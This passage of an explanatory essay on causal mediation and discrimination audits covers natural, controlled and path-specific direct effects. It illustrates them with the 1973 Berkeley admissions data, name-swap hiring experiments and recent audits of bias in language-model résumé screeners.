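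An effect is therefore direct only relative to a list of mediators. This employer would pass an audit by post, because the invented applicants have no contacts. Bertrand and Mullainathan name this as a weakness of their own study, because many people find jobs through social networks, which an audit of newspaper advertisements can't cover.

### Language models and the tails

Language models now do part of the screening, and researchers can test them with very large numbers of name swaps. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models from 2024 write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. The first three sentences of a summary reported facts, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. In a hiring simulation, two of the models then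 acted as recruiters and scored applicants from 1 to 10.

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the recruiters read the résumés. When the recruiters read only the assessing sentence, the group averages were nearly equal, but the scores of individual résumés became less stable. With GPT-4o-mini as the recruiter, the share of cases in which the scores for a résumé's eight versions differed by two points or more rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. With Gemma, it rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. The typical change stayed near zero and the large shifts favoured no group overall, so an auditor who compared only group averages would have missed them.

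These shifts could come from the names or from random variation in the models' output. Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. They looked at résumés where a new name changed the wording of the assessing sentence unusually strongly. In 72% to 88% of those cases, keeping the old name and changing only the seed also changed the wording unusually strongly.

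If the seed captured all the randomness, any change in score under a fixed seed would be a case-level effect of the name. The name might still only reshuffle the outcomes, as the address did in the xor policy, and leave each résumé with the same odds under either name. Two runs per version are too few to tell whether it does, and the researchers did not control some other sources of variation in how the models run.

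*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on four models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job advertisement. Replacing a name with one associated with another race or sex pushed résumés out of the top five nearly half the time, but using a different name from the same group did so about as often. With one model, replacing line breaks with spaces did so 73% of the time. These rankings clearly depend on the name. To show that they depend on race, an auditor would have to find that swaps between groups either change the rankings more than swaps within groups do or shift scores in a consistent direction.

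### A screener that reads only the postcode

Suppose a screener looks only at postcodes, interviewing everyone from the north of a city and nobody from the south. The north is home to 80% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants. Changing the name on an application never changes the decision, so the controlled direct effect of the name is zero at every m and in every case. That is correct for names, but the screener still interviews 80% of white applicants and only 30% of Black applicants.

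A name swap can't reveal this gap, because both versions of the application have the same postcode. The controlled direct effect leaves out all influence that travels through the fields held fixed. The lender who scored applicants only by months out of work would therefore also pass, even though applicants with unfamiliar names had been out of work longer because of their names.

The direct effect of race depends on which fields M includes. If M includes the postcode, race has no direct effect on this screener's decisions either. If M contains only qualifications, and landlords' prejudice has kept Black families out of the north, then any part of the 50-point gap that arises this way counts as a direct effect of race.

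Real employers respond to addresses too. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random, and the callback rate rose by about half a percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share of college graduates in the applicant's postcode area. The callback gap between names excludes this effect because both sets of names got equally good neighbourhoods. If real Black applicants lived in areas where the share of graduates was 20 points lower, their addresses would lower their callback rate by about another point.

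Holding the remaining fields fixed has the same limitation even when the auditor changes race or sex directly. Barach (2026) made such changes in census income data and court data on reoffending in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, then corrected the decisions that changed. The disparity between groups shrank but did not disappear, because features such as education also carry information about the protected attributes.

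An auditor can swap postcodes as easily as names, and this screener would fail that test. To draw a conclusion about race from the result, the auditor also needs an account of how race affects where people live. Path-specific effects can include the path from race through postcode to the screener's decision, and the PopResume audit, discussed below, applies such effects to language models.

### What else a name conveys

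An employer who rejects a résumé with the name Lakisha may be reacting to the social class that the name suggests. That possibility matters if someone reports the callback gap as an effect of race, but not if they claim only that names affect callbacks.

For each first name, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the share of babies' mothers who had finished high school. Among girls, it was 61% for the Black-sounding names and 92% for the white-sounding ones. If class explained the callback gap, names with better-educated mothers should also get more callbacks within each group of race and sex. The correlation was negative in all four groups, though not statistically significant in any.

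The test assumes employers know that Kenya is a more middle-class name than Latonya. An employer who associates every distinctively Black name with poverty would produce the same result. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names per group and far more applications, and detected no differences between names of the same race and sex. This suggests that employers mainly infer race and sex from a name, but they may still hold beliefs about the class of the whole group.

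*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight newer language models on Chilean surnames, some of which belong to a recognisable elite. When the models guessed people's schools and universities from surnames alone, seven of the eight gave elite surnames significantly better odds of high status than common ones. But when the models scored applications that differed only in surname, five of the eight scored those with elite and common surnames within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other, a margin fixed in advance. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. So a model can associate a surname with class without giving the surname much weight in a decision, at least on average.

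### Names and résumés that never go together

Requiring a zero at every m includes some strange combinations, such as a Greg who captained the women's rowing team at college. The effect exists for these combinations even if no such applicant does. Richardson and Rotnitzky restrict the controlled direct effect to cases where someone can describe a definite intervention on the mediator, which nobody can do in many studies. With a résumé, the intervention is typing it, and the employer or the model will then respond in some way.

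We can't estimate the effect for such pairs from past records, which contain no cases to average. An experiment can measure it, but an employer may reject Greg because the application looks like a mistake.

Whether these pairs matter depends on the claim. If a company says that its screener never uses names, one odd résumé on which the name changes the decision refutes it. A regulator who wants to know how many real applicants lose interviews can leave out combinations that never occur, as long as they disclose the omission. Bertrand and Mullainathan stayed close to real applicants. They built their résumés from genuine ones, and their nine Black-sounding women's names accounted for 7.1% of all Black births in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979.

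## Sex and admission at Berkeley in 1973: the natural direct effect

In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell analysed the records in *Science* in 1975. Each department made its own decisions, so they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. This comparison slightly favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant, many of them in the humanities and social sciences. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that no one sued the university, although retellings often say someone did.

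Pearl treats sex as the proxy, P, and the choice of department as the mediator, M. Sex can affect admission, Y, indirectly by influencing where people apply, and directly if a committee responds to an applicant's sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that Pearl reads the direct effect as intentional discrimination.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

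| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.3% | −14.2 |

The total effect of being a woman, including any effect through the choice of department, is therefore −14.2 points if the men and women who applied were comparable in other ways.

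### Everything else the same

The 1996 court ruling on discrimination requires "everything else" to have been the same, which at Berkeley includes the department. Pearl therefore keeps each person's mediator, the department, at the value it would have had without the change of sex. Hypothetically assigning everyone to department A and comparing the decisions would give a controlled direct effect, but few women applied to that department, and the ruling concerns what happened to a particular person.

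Let P = 0 stand for a man and P = 1 for a woman. For each applicant, M(0) is the department they would choose as a man and M(1) the one they would choose as a woman. Y(p, m) is the decision if their sex were p and their department m, with 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. For a change from man to woman,

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

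The direct effect is the change in admissions if committees treated everyone as a woman instead of a man, while everyone still applied to the department they would have chosen as a man. The indirect effect is the change if everyone applied to the department they would have chosen as a woman, while committees still treated them as men. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had already defined the direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect".

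The case-level version requires Y(1, M(0)) to equal Y(0, M(0)) for the person in the case, which Pearl calls a literal translation of the court's criterion. As with the total effect, an average effect of zero does not imply that this equality holds for each person. The court's criterion may also be narrower than the law. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that the federal statute on employment discrimination forbids a practice if sex was a motivating factor, even when other factors also motivated it.

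The natural effects and the total effect obey a law that looks odd at first:

total effect (man to woman) = natural direct effect (man to woman) − natural indirect effect (woman to man)

To see why, we can change an applicant from man to woman in two steps. First we change the sex and keep the department fixed, which takes the decision from Y(0, M(0)) to Y(1, M(0)). Then we change the department to the one the applicant would have as a woman, which takes the decision to Y(1, M(1)). Committees already treat the applicant as a woman in the second step, so that step is the reverse of the indirect effect of going from woman to man. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, as three points and ten added up to 13 for the bookkeeping firm.

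### The patient who takes aspirin only with the drug

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled effects with a medical example. A drug causes headaches, so some patients take aspirin with it. Suppose one patient takes aspirin if and only if he takes the drug. He recovers if he takes both, but not if he takes only one or neither.

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | No recovery | No recovery |
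| Drug | No recovery | Recovery |

Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin. If his aspirin is held at that level, the drug has no effect on him, so its natural direct effect is zero. But if a doctor fixes his aspirin at one tablet, the drug cures him, so the controlled direct effect at that level is 1.

The natural indirect effect is also zero, because aspirin without the drug doesn't help him. But the total effect is 1, since the drug makes him take aspirin and then works. So an auditor who shows that a proxy has neither a natural direct nor a natural indirect effect has not shown that it has no effect. The law still holds, because the indirect effect of going from drug to no drug is −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1.

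The natural direct effect matters here if the manufacturer plans to remove the side effect. Patients would then take only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug, and the new version would be useless to this patient. No controlled direct effect measures how the new version would work across the whole population, because each one fixes the same dose of aspirin for everybody.

Suppose a university's physics department would admit a certain applicant as a man but not as a woman. She knows this and applies to history, which ignores sex. Her sex has no natural direct effect on the decision if the reference is the department she chose, but it has a controlled direct effect when the department is fixed as physics. If women avoid the departments that discriminate, a natural direct effect based on where women actually applied will not reflect the discrimination.

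### The Berkeley arithmetic

To estimate the natural direct effect from the table, take the difference between women's and men's admission rates in each department and weight it by the number of men who applied there:

(20 × 825 + 5 × 560 − 3 × 325 + 2 × 417 − 4 × 191 + 1 × 373) ÷ 2,691 = +7.0 points

If men had kept their departments and committees had treated them as women, their admission rate would have risen by seven points. This is only an estimate, and the assumptions behind it need examining, but the same method fills in the four combinations of treatment and department:

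| | Departments men chose | Departments women chose |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| Treated as women | 51.5% | 30.3% |

The total effect of −14.2 is the change from the top left to the bottom right. It is the sum of +7.0 and −21.2 going down and then across, or of −14.2 and approximately 0 going across and then down.

For a change from man to woman, the natural direct effect is +7.0 points and the natural indirect effect is −14.2. They sum to −7.2, not to the total effect of −14.2. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, explains that the indirect effect and the total minus the direct effect answer different questions about the mediator. The indirect effect shows how much of the total the mediator could produce alone, and at Berkeley the choice of department could produce all of it. The total minus the direct effect shows how much depends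 on the mediator's response. This is −21.2 points, larger than the whole gap, because women would have been ahead without the difference in departments.

These effects correspond to different policies. If the university had hidden applicants' sex and committees had treated everyone as they treated men, the gap would still have been about 14 points. If women had applied to departments in the same proportions as men, and each department had still admitted women at its actual rate, women's overall admission rate would have been seven points higher than men's.

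### Men's departments or women's?

The second column of the last table contains another direct effect of being a woman, with the departments women chose as the reference. It is the natural direct effect of a change from woman to man, with the sign reversed. The effect is 0.01 points when calculated from the rounded percentages and about 0.1 points, or two extra admissions among 1,835 women, when calculated from the exact counts, which the statistics program R includes as a sample dataset. With men's departments as the reference, the exact counts give an effect of 7.1 points instead of 7.0.

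The two references give such different answers because the effect of sex on admission varied by department. Department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's, received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. With men's choices as weights, it contributes 6.1 of the 7.0 points. Departments C and E, where women's rates were slightly lower than men's, received 54% of the women's applications and 19% of the men's. With women's choices as weights, these two departments contribute −1.8 points and the other four contribute +1.8.

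So the second result is close to zero only because opposite differences cancel. Still, most of the departmental differences could be due to chance. If we treat each decision as independent, department A's difference is about five standard errors from zero, and none of the others is much more than one. The overall effects have standard errors of about 2.5 percentage points when departments are weighted by where men applied and 1.6 when weighted by where women applied. The first is larger partly because department B, where only 25 women applied, gets a fifth of the weight.

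The appropriate reference depends on whose treatment is in question. For the women who applied in 1973, the reference is their own departments, and on average they would not have done better if committees had treated them as men. The seven points are how much better men would have done if committees had treated them as women. A report that gives "the" direct effect of sex at Berkeley should name its reference, because the choice changes the result from nothing to seven points.

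### From admission records to a natural effect

Nobody has observed Y(1, M(0)) for an applicant who would choose different departments as a man and as a woman. Calculating its average from the records takes three steps.

1. Sort applicants by the department they would choose as a man. The average is then the sum over departments of E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × Pr(M(0) = m). This holds in any model.
2. Replace E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] with E[Y(1, m)]. This is valid if Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), which statisticians call the cross-world condition.
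3. Replace the remaining terms with observed ones. The admission rate of women who applied to department m stands in for E[Y(1, m)], and the share of men who applied there stands in for Pr(M(0) = m). This requires that sex, department and admission have no common causes outside the model.

Subtracting the men's admission rate gives what Pearl calls the mediation formula:

natural direct effect = Σ {E[Y | P = 1, M = m] − E[Y | P = 0, M = m]} × Pr(M = m | P = 0), summed over all departments m

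The formula is the weighted average that produced the seven points. If researchers have recorded common causes of department and admission that sex does not affect, they can apply the formula within each group of applicants who share those characteristics and then average the results.

An unrecorded common cause makes the formula give wrong answers. Suppose there are two departments, physics and English, and half of each sex is good at mathematics. Both departments admit 80% of applicants who are good at mathematics and 20% of the rest, and neither considers sex. Ninety percent of men apply to physics, whether or not they are good at mathematics. Among women, 80% of those who are good at mathematics apply to physics, but 20% of the others do.

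Men are then admitted at a rate of 50% in both departments. Women are admitted at a rate of 68% in physics, where most female applicants are good at mathematics, and 32% in English. The formula gives 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 18 = +14.4 points, although no committee responds to sex. The error is in the third step, because the women who chose physics are not typical of women.

Something similar could explain department A. If only unusually strong women applied there, their 82% admission rate is weak evidence of how its committee would have treated the average applicant if that applicant had been a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reproduce a diagram from one of Pearl's books that adds career objectives and an unrecorded aptitude to the Berkeley case. Randomly assigning the proxy would not solve the problem because, as Pearl points out, randomising the first variable in a chain does not remove a common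 cause of the mediator and the outcome.

### A condition that links two incompatible worlds

The cross-world condition is that the department an applicant would choose as a man is independent of whether a given department would admit the same applicant as a woman. Unlike the other assumptions, it relates two facts that no record contains together, since nobody applies both as a man and as a woman.

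Robins and Greenland objected that no ordinary experiment can test this. One experiment could assign both sex and department at random, if that were possible, and measure E[Y(1, m)]. Another could assign only sex and record the departments people chose, which would give the distribution of M(0). But the first experiment would not show which department each of its participants would have chosen as a man. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) explains that a test would have to observe a person under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other.

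The condition fails if sex affects something that influences both the department and the decision. Career objectives are a likely example, if they influence committees as well as applicants' choice of department. The decision Y(1, m) would then depend on the objectives the applicant would have had as a woman, and the department M(0) on those the applicant would have had as a man. The same temperament and family shape both sets of objectives, so the two sets are related. Recording the objectives does not help, because each applicant's record contains only one set.

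Andrews and Didelez show that the condition can also fail when every testable assumption holds. They imagine a gene that slows older people's walking by damaging their knees. Knee replacement removes this effect, but the gene also causes bad scars after surgery, which lower quality of life. So the gene affects walking speed only in people who have not had surgery, and it affects quality of life at a given walking speed only in people who have had it. Nothing confounds walking speed and quality of life within either group, but the gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life after surgery, so the mediation formula can give the wrong direct effect.

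In simulations of this example with a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the formula's error stayed within four percentage points for values the researchers considered plausible. That error could still be large relative to a small effect. In one case, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7.

Without the cross-world condition, data can only limit the effect to a range. Robins and Richardson worked out such bounds for a mediator with two values, and the same reasoning extends to six departments. The bounds come from two extreme assumptions about each department. Either the people who would choose it as men are those it would be most likely to admit as women, or they are those it would be least likely to admit. With men's departments as the reference, the Berkeley percentages then allow a natural direct effect from about −32 to +49 points. Under the cross-world condition,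 the effect is 7.0 points, but without that condition even a larger sample could not reduce the range to a single value.

If changing an applicant's sex would make the same difference in every department, the natural direct effect equals the controlled one and the condition is unnecessary. This assumption fails at Berkeley because the effect of sex in department A differs from its effect in other departments.

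Pearl argues that the condition follows from an ordinary causal model if the background factors that influence the choice of department are independent of those that influence the decision. He considers this not much different from the assumption of no common causes that researchers make routinely. But an experiment could in principle expose a common cause within one world, whereas Richardson and Rotnitzky note that no randomised trial could detect a dependence between outcomes in incompatible worlds.

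### Splitting the exposure in two

One reply to Robins and Greenland's objection is to replace the impossible combination with a possible one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) uses the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. Smoking raises blood pressure and causes heart attacks, and a researcher wants to know how much of the effect on heart attacks does not go through blood pressure. If nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in the smoke affects blood pressure, then people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would have the blood pressure of non-smokers and all the other effects of smoking.

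A trial of such cigarettes would measure in a single world what Y(1, M(0)) defines by combining two. Effects defined this way are called separable effects. Under these assumptions, and without confounding, the mediation formula predicts the trial's result from data on ordinary smokers and non-smokers. An actual trial could refute this prediction, but not the cross-world condition.

For admissions, the obvious way to split sex is into the sex a committee reads on an application and the sex in which the applicant has lived. If researchers took the applications men had sent, changed only the stated sex and gave them to the same departments, the average decision would estimate E[Y(1, M(0))]. This resembles studies that swap the names on invented résumés, but here real applicants chose their own departments, so the effect is natural rather than controlled.

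*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) states the requirement for splitting the exposure in two at the level of individuals: the part that changes the mediator must not affect the outcome in any other way, and the other part must not affect the mediator. Letters of recommendation that describe women differently would violate this requirement if department is the only mediator, because a woman's life would then influence the decision through the letters as well as through department.

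Researchers disagree about whether every claim about mediation needs such a split. The writer of *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, a blog post about a workshop at the Isaac Newton Institute, worries that demanding one would make statisticians unpopular with scientists. Thomas Richardson replied that his academic training had not required him to be popular. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) gives assumptions under which a cross-world quantity equals a mixture of single-world effects.

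### Drawing departments at random

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012; first appeared in 2006) defines a direct effect without counterfactuals, by comparing two procedures. In both, a lottery assigns applicants to departments with the probabilities found among men. Committees treat applicants as women in one procedure and as men in the other, and the direct effect is the difference between the two admission rates.

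The procedure needs only the proportions of men who apply to each department, not the department each person would have chosen as a man. These proportions can come from a separate group of people, so the procedure requires no assumption about the same person in two worlds. It requires that treating everyone as a man and drawing their departments from the distribution for men gives the same admission rate as letting men choose for themselves. This fails if an unrecorded factor influences both department choice and admission. It also fails if something that sex affects, such as career objectives, influences both, and Didelez and colleagues then regard the natural direct effect as undefined.

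They give two examples of studies that could carry out such a procedure. In a placebo trial, every patient receives a tablet, so the psychological effect of being treated arises in the same way for everyone, but only some tablets contain the drug. In a promotion study, managers decide whom to promote after reading the CVs of real men and women, all changed to state that the candidate is male. Any remaining difference in promotions between the men and the women is an indirect effect of sex through qualifications.

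Didelez and colleagues concede that such designs are rare, so they recommend a more general quantity, the standardized direct effect, which lets the researcher choose any distribution of the mediator. At Berkeley, one could use the distribution of all 4,526 applicants across departments. On the University of Pennsylvania page, this calculation gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The direct effect is four points, which lies between the other two direct effects.

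The lottery version is weaker than the court's criterion because it concerns groups and cannot describe what would have happened to one employee. Andrews and Didelez warn that direct and indirect effects based on random draws may not add up to the total effect.

### Does the choice of department excuse the gap?

A direct effect near zero shows only that the committees did not respond to sex within departments. Concluding that the university did not discriminate also requires judging the effect through department choice to be acceptable. In the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, this judgment treats department choice as a resolving variable, one that the protected attribute influences in a way that "we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if some causal path leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable.

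If department choice is a resolving variable, the path from sex through department to admission is acceptable and only the direct path is suspect. Otherwise, the whole 14-point gap needs an explanation. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint, because every path from sex is treated as a problem until someone justifies it. If no variable is resolving, then under the definition sex can have no causal influence on admission, though the two can still be correlated.

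Unresolved discrimination depends on whether a path exists, not on the size of an average effect. A direct arrow from sex to admission at Berkeley would so count as unresolved discrimination even though its effects almost cancel when averaged over the departments women applied to. The higher admission rate for women in department A would be an example, unless the women who applied there were stronger candidates than the men.

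Data cannot replace the judgement. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has named the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can always determine whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal graphs that generate the same joint distribution. In one, every path from the attribute to the best predictor passes through the resolving variable, while in the other a path bypasses it.

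People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about whether to accept department choice as an excuse. Two reasons to accept it are that adults choose their own fields and that a committee in English cannot admit people who apply to physics. But Bickel and his colleagues thought that earlier stages of education had steered women towards crowded fields. Someone who holds the university responsible for the number of places it funds in each field may also reject the excuse, even if every committee was fair.

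### Is the choice of department part of what sex is?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to modularity, an assumption that both sides share. Modularity means that each causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Pearl's diagram relies on this assumption because it shows sex and department choice as separate things with an arrow between them. The natural direct effect also requires modularity, since it involves changing how committees treat people while the departments remain as they were.

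They argue that the assumption is a mistake for categories like sex, and use religion to explain why. Catholics attend Mass and accept the authority of the Pope. These practices are part of being Catholic, so it would be odd to call them effects of it. If all Catholics began attending a synagogue on Saturdays, one could not assume that "Catholic" still had the same meaning and the same influence on everything else. A single Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing the religion, so the problem concerns the social category and not what researchers can do to an individual.

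Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category includes the expectation that men do mathematics and women do not. They give the example of a professor who rejects applicants with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but few people would see it as the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination. Sex is different because people treat men and women differently in many areas of life, including which subjects they encourage them to study. Researchers who use a causal diagram represent these patterns as separate "effects" of sex, then remove them to isolate discrimination. But without these patterns, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, there would be no reason to regard the remaining direct effect as discrimination. How committees would treat women if both sexes applied to the same departments may therefore not show whether Berkeley's actual practice was discriminatory.

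In Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu shows how the choice of mediators can produce disagreements about discrimination. Two analysts may agree that race affects wages partly because employers sort workers into different parts of the labour market by race. If one treats a worker's position in the labour market as a mediator and the other counts its effect as part of the direct effect, they will report different direct effects, and perhaps different amounts of discrimination, without disagreeing about any causal fact. If the Berkeley diagram left out department, the direct effect of sex would be −14.2 points.

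Pearl holds that an intervention can be meaningful even if nobody can carry it out, so sex can be a cause even if it is impossible to change a person's sex. This does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who accept that a theorist may imagine impossible interventions but deny that the category would remain the same category afterwards. Causal modellers can also reply that a diagram makes its assumptions visible, so that a critic can redraw it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that this is useful and want diagrams to show what constitutes a category as well as what it causes.

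A more practical answer relies on Kilbertus and colleagues' distinction between an attribute and its proxies. Changing the sex stated on an application is a well-defined intervention whatever sex consists of, and it would show how a committee responds to that entry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that the committee responds to everything it associates with the entry, including ideas about who belongs in mathematics. We don't need to separate sex from what is associated with it if we claim only that Berkeley's committees would have made the same decisions with a different sex on the form. We do need to separate them to claim that the 14-point gap came from women's choices and not from their sex, because that claim treats those choices as something apart from being a woman.

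## Language models that score résumés: path-specific effects

Choice of department was the only mediator at Berkeley, but a résumé contains several. Men and women tend to have different names, degrees, years of work and gaps between jobs, and a screener may respond to any of these. Someone who accepts gender's influence through some of these mediators but objects to it through others needs to measure a path-specific effect.

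### Choosing the arrows

Pearl defines the path-specific effect as the total effect of the proxy in a modified causal model. The analyst chooses which arrows pass on the change in the proxy, and every other arrow keeps passing on the value from before the change.

Pearl's worked example has three abstract equations, which fit the case of a career break well. Let P be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman.

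- C ← years of career break, which depend on P
- M ← 10 − C − P (years of experience)
- Y ← 5M, minus 6 if there was a break (score)

Suppose an applicant would take no break as a man and a two-year break as a woman. The applicant would have ten years of experience and a score of 50 as a man, but seven years and a score of 29 as a woman. The total effect of being a woman rather than a man on the score is −21.

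To find how much of this comes from experience lost during the break, we choose the arrows from sex to break, from break to experience and from experience to score. Then we work down the list:

1. The break takes its new value, two years.
2. Experience responds to the new break but to the old sex, so it is eight years.
3. The score responds to the new experience but to the old break, so it is 40.

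The effect along this route is 40 − 50 = −10. The same method gives −6 for the screener's penalty for the gap itself, and −5 for the year of experience the applicant loses for reasons other than the break. The natural direct effect is the special case in which we choose only the arrow from the proxy to the action, and the natural indirect effect is the case in which we choose all the others.

A zero for the chosen arrows excuses whatever travels along the rest.

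### 60,884 invented applicants

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used path-specific effects to audit language models that score résumés. They drew nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44 from a US census survey, which supplied each person's sex, race, age, state and education. They added years of experience using a model fitted to a long-running household survey. They chose first names from Social Security records to match sex and age, and surnames from census figures to match race. Fixed rules turned each of the 60,884 profiles into a résumé.

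In this analysis, men's and women's qualifications differ roughly as they do in the population, so sex can affect the score through qualifications. A name-swap audit excludes such effects because it gives men and women equal qualifications. Including them requires the extra assumption that differences between men and women of the same age and race are effects of sex. But everyone in the sample already works in the occupation, so some of the differences may come from who enters it.

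Four language models read the résumés as text, and four models that accept images read them as images, once without and once with a computer-generated photo of the applicant. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Each scored how well the applicant suited the job, from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats and two protected attributes (sex and race) make 30 settings. Four models were tested in each setting, which gives 120 evaluations.

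The researchers sort the mediators into two groups, following American employment law. An employer whose practice disadvantages a protected group can plead business necessity by showing that the disparity comes from job-related criteria. Education and experience form the job-related group, while the other contains name and address, which the researchers associate with redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Names had no direct effect on the screener that looked only at postcodes, but an audit of this kind would attribute its racial gap to the address.

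### Two orders of intervention

For a change from woman to man, Yu and colleagues first switch the direct arrow and then the mediators. Suppose that after the first step the average scores are as follows:

| | Women's qualifications | Men's qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Women's names and addresses | 60 | 64 |
| Men's names and addresses | 61 | 69 |

The whole indirect effect is nine points, from 60 to 69. If we switch qualifications first, the score rises four points, then five more when we switch names and addresses. In the other order, names and addresses add one point and qualifications add eight. The order matters because this scorer gives men's qualifications more points when they come with men's names.

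Yu and colleagues note that the two groups of mediators may influence each other, which leaves no uniquely correct order, so they average the two. In the example, qualifications get six points and names and addresses get three. The two parts then always add up to the indirect effect, and that effect and the direct effect add up to the total. (Their indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect, the version that came to −21.2 points at Berkeley.)

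The average effect can be zero even when the scorer responds to qualifications. For example, men's qualifications might add four points under women's names and subtract four under men's.

The definition must also cover paths that run through both groups. If living in a certain state affects a person's education, the researchers count that path with names and addresses. Their split therefore depends only on which arrows leaving the protected attribute are switched, which affects whether the effects can be determined from data.

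### What the audit found

| Pattern | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé has no photo and does not state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving a total effect near zero | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through name and address only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both | 53 of 120 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers fit three of these patterns. The total effect of being a man was −0.03 points, so an auditor who compared only overall scores would have found almost no difference. The estimated parts of that effect were a direct effect of −0.88 points, +1.63 through qualifications, and −0.78 through name and address.

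In 38 of the 53 evaluations with both indirect effects, the two had opposite signs, so one favoured the group that the other disadvantaged. For most of the models that scored accountants, qualifications favoured men, while names and addresses favoured women.

Yu and colleagues treat an effect as negligible if its 95% confidence interval includes zero, so their label "qualifications only" means that the audit did not detect any other effect. When Llama 3.1 scored teachers, the result got this label, with an effect of 0.83 points in favour of men. But the interval for name and address ran from −0.57 to 0.67, so that effect could have been nearly as large.

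With thousands of résumés per occupation, the rule also picks up effects too small to matter to an applicant. In one of the 53 evaluations, a model called InternVL scored construction labourers on a 100-point scale, and race changed its scores by 0.006 points through qualifications and 0.007 through name and address.

### A direct effect with nothing to carry it

The 49 direct effects look like the most serious finding. Yu and colleagues conclude that removing explicit demographic information does not prevent discrimination, because a model can infer sex or race from a name or an education and use that inference. This mechanism is plausible, but by their own definition, an influence that reaches the scorer through the name is part of the effect through name and address, not the direct effect.

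The published rules for writing these résumés make no use of sex or race. Email addresses come from the name, graduation years from age and degree, and the number of past jobs from years of experience. The rules draw schools, employers and job descriptions at random from lists for each occupation. If we changed an applicant's sex and kept the exact name, state, degree, experience and age, the résumé would read the same apart from those random draws. The true direct effect is therefore zero in all 80 evaluations without photos, 40 of text and 40 of plain images. The analysis found a direct effect in 28 of the text evaluations and 21 of the image evaluations, while chance would produce about four such findings across all 80.

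An appendix on grouping explains how this can happen. Some names and states are rare, which makes estimates unstable, so the researchers replaced the exact values with broad categories before estimating the effects:

- First names became male-typical, female-typical or neutral, with a cut-off at 75% of bearers. A second grouping sorted them by the age of the people who typically have them.
- Surnames became Asian, Black, White or neutral, with a cut-off at 50%.
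- The states became four regions.
- Seven levels of education became three. Associate's and bachelor's degrees share the middle one.

The scorer used the exact values, but the analysis held only the categories fixed. Suppose a scorer ignores sex and gives ten points more for a bachelor's degree than for an associate's degree, and the analysis puts both degrees in its middle category. If 90% of the men and 80% of the women in that category have a bachelor's degree, the men score one point higher on average. The analysis then counts that point as a direct effect of sex. If it had used the exact degrees, it would instead have counted the point as an effect through qualifications, which the law may allow.

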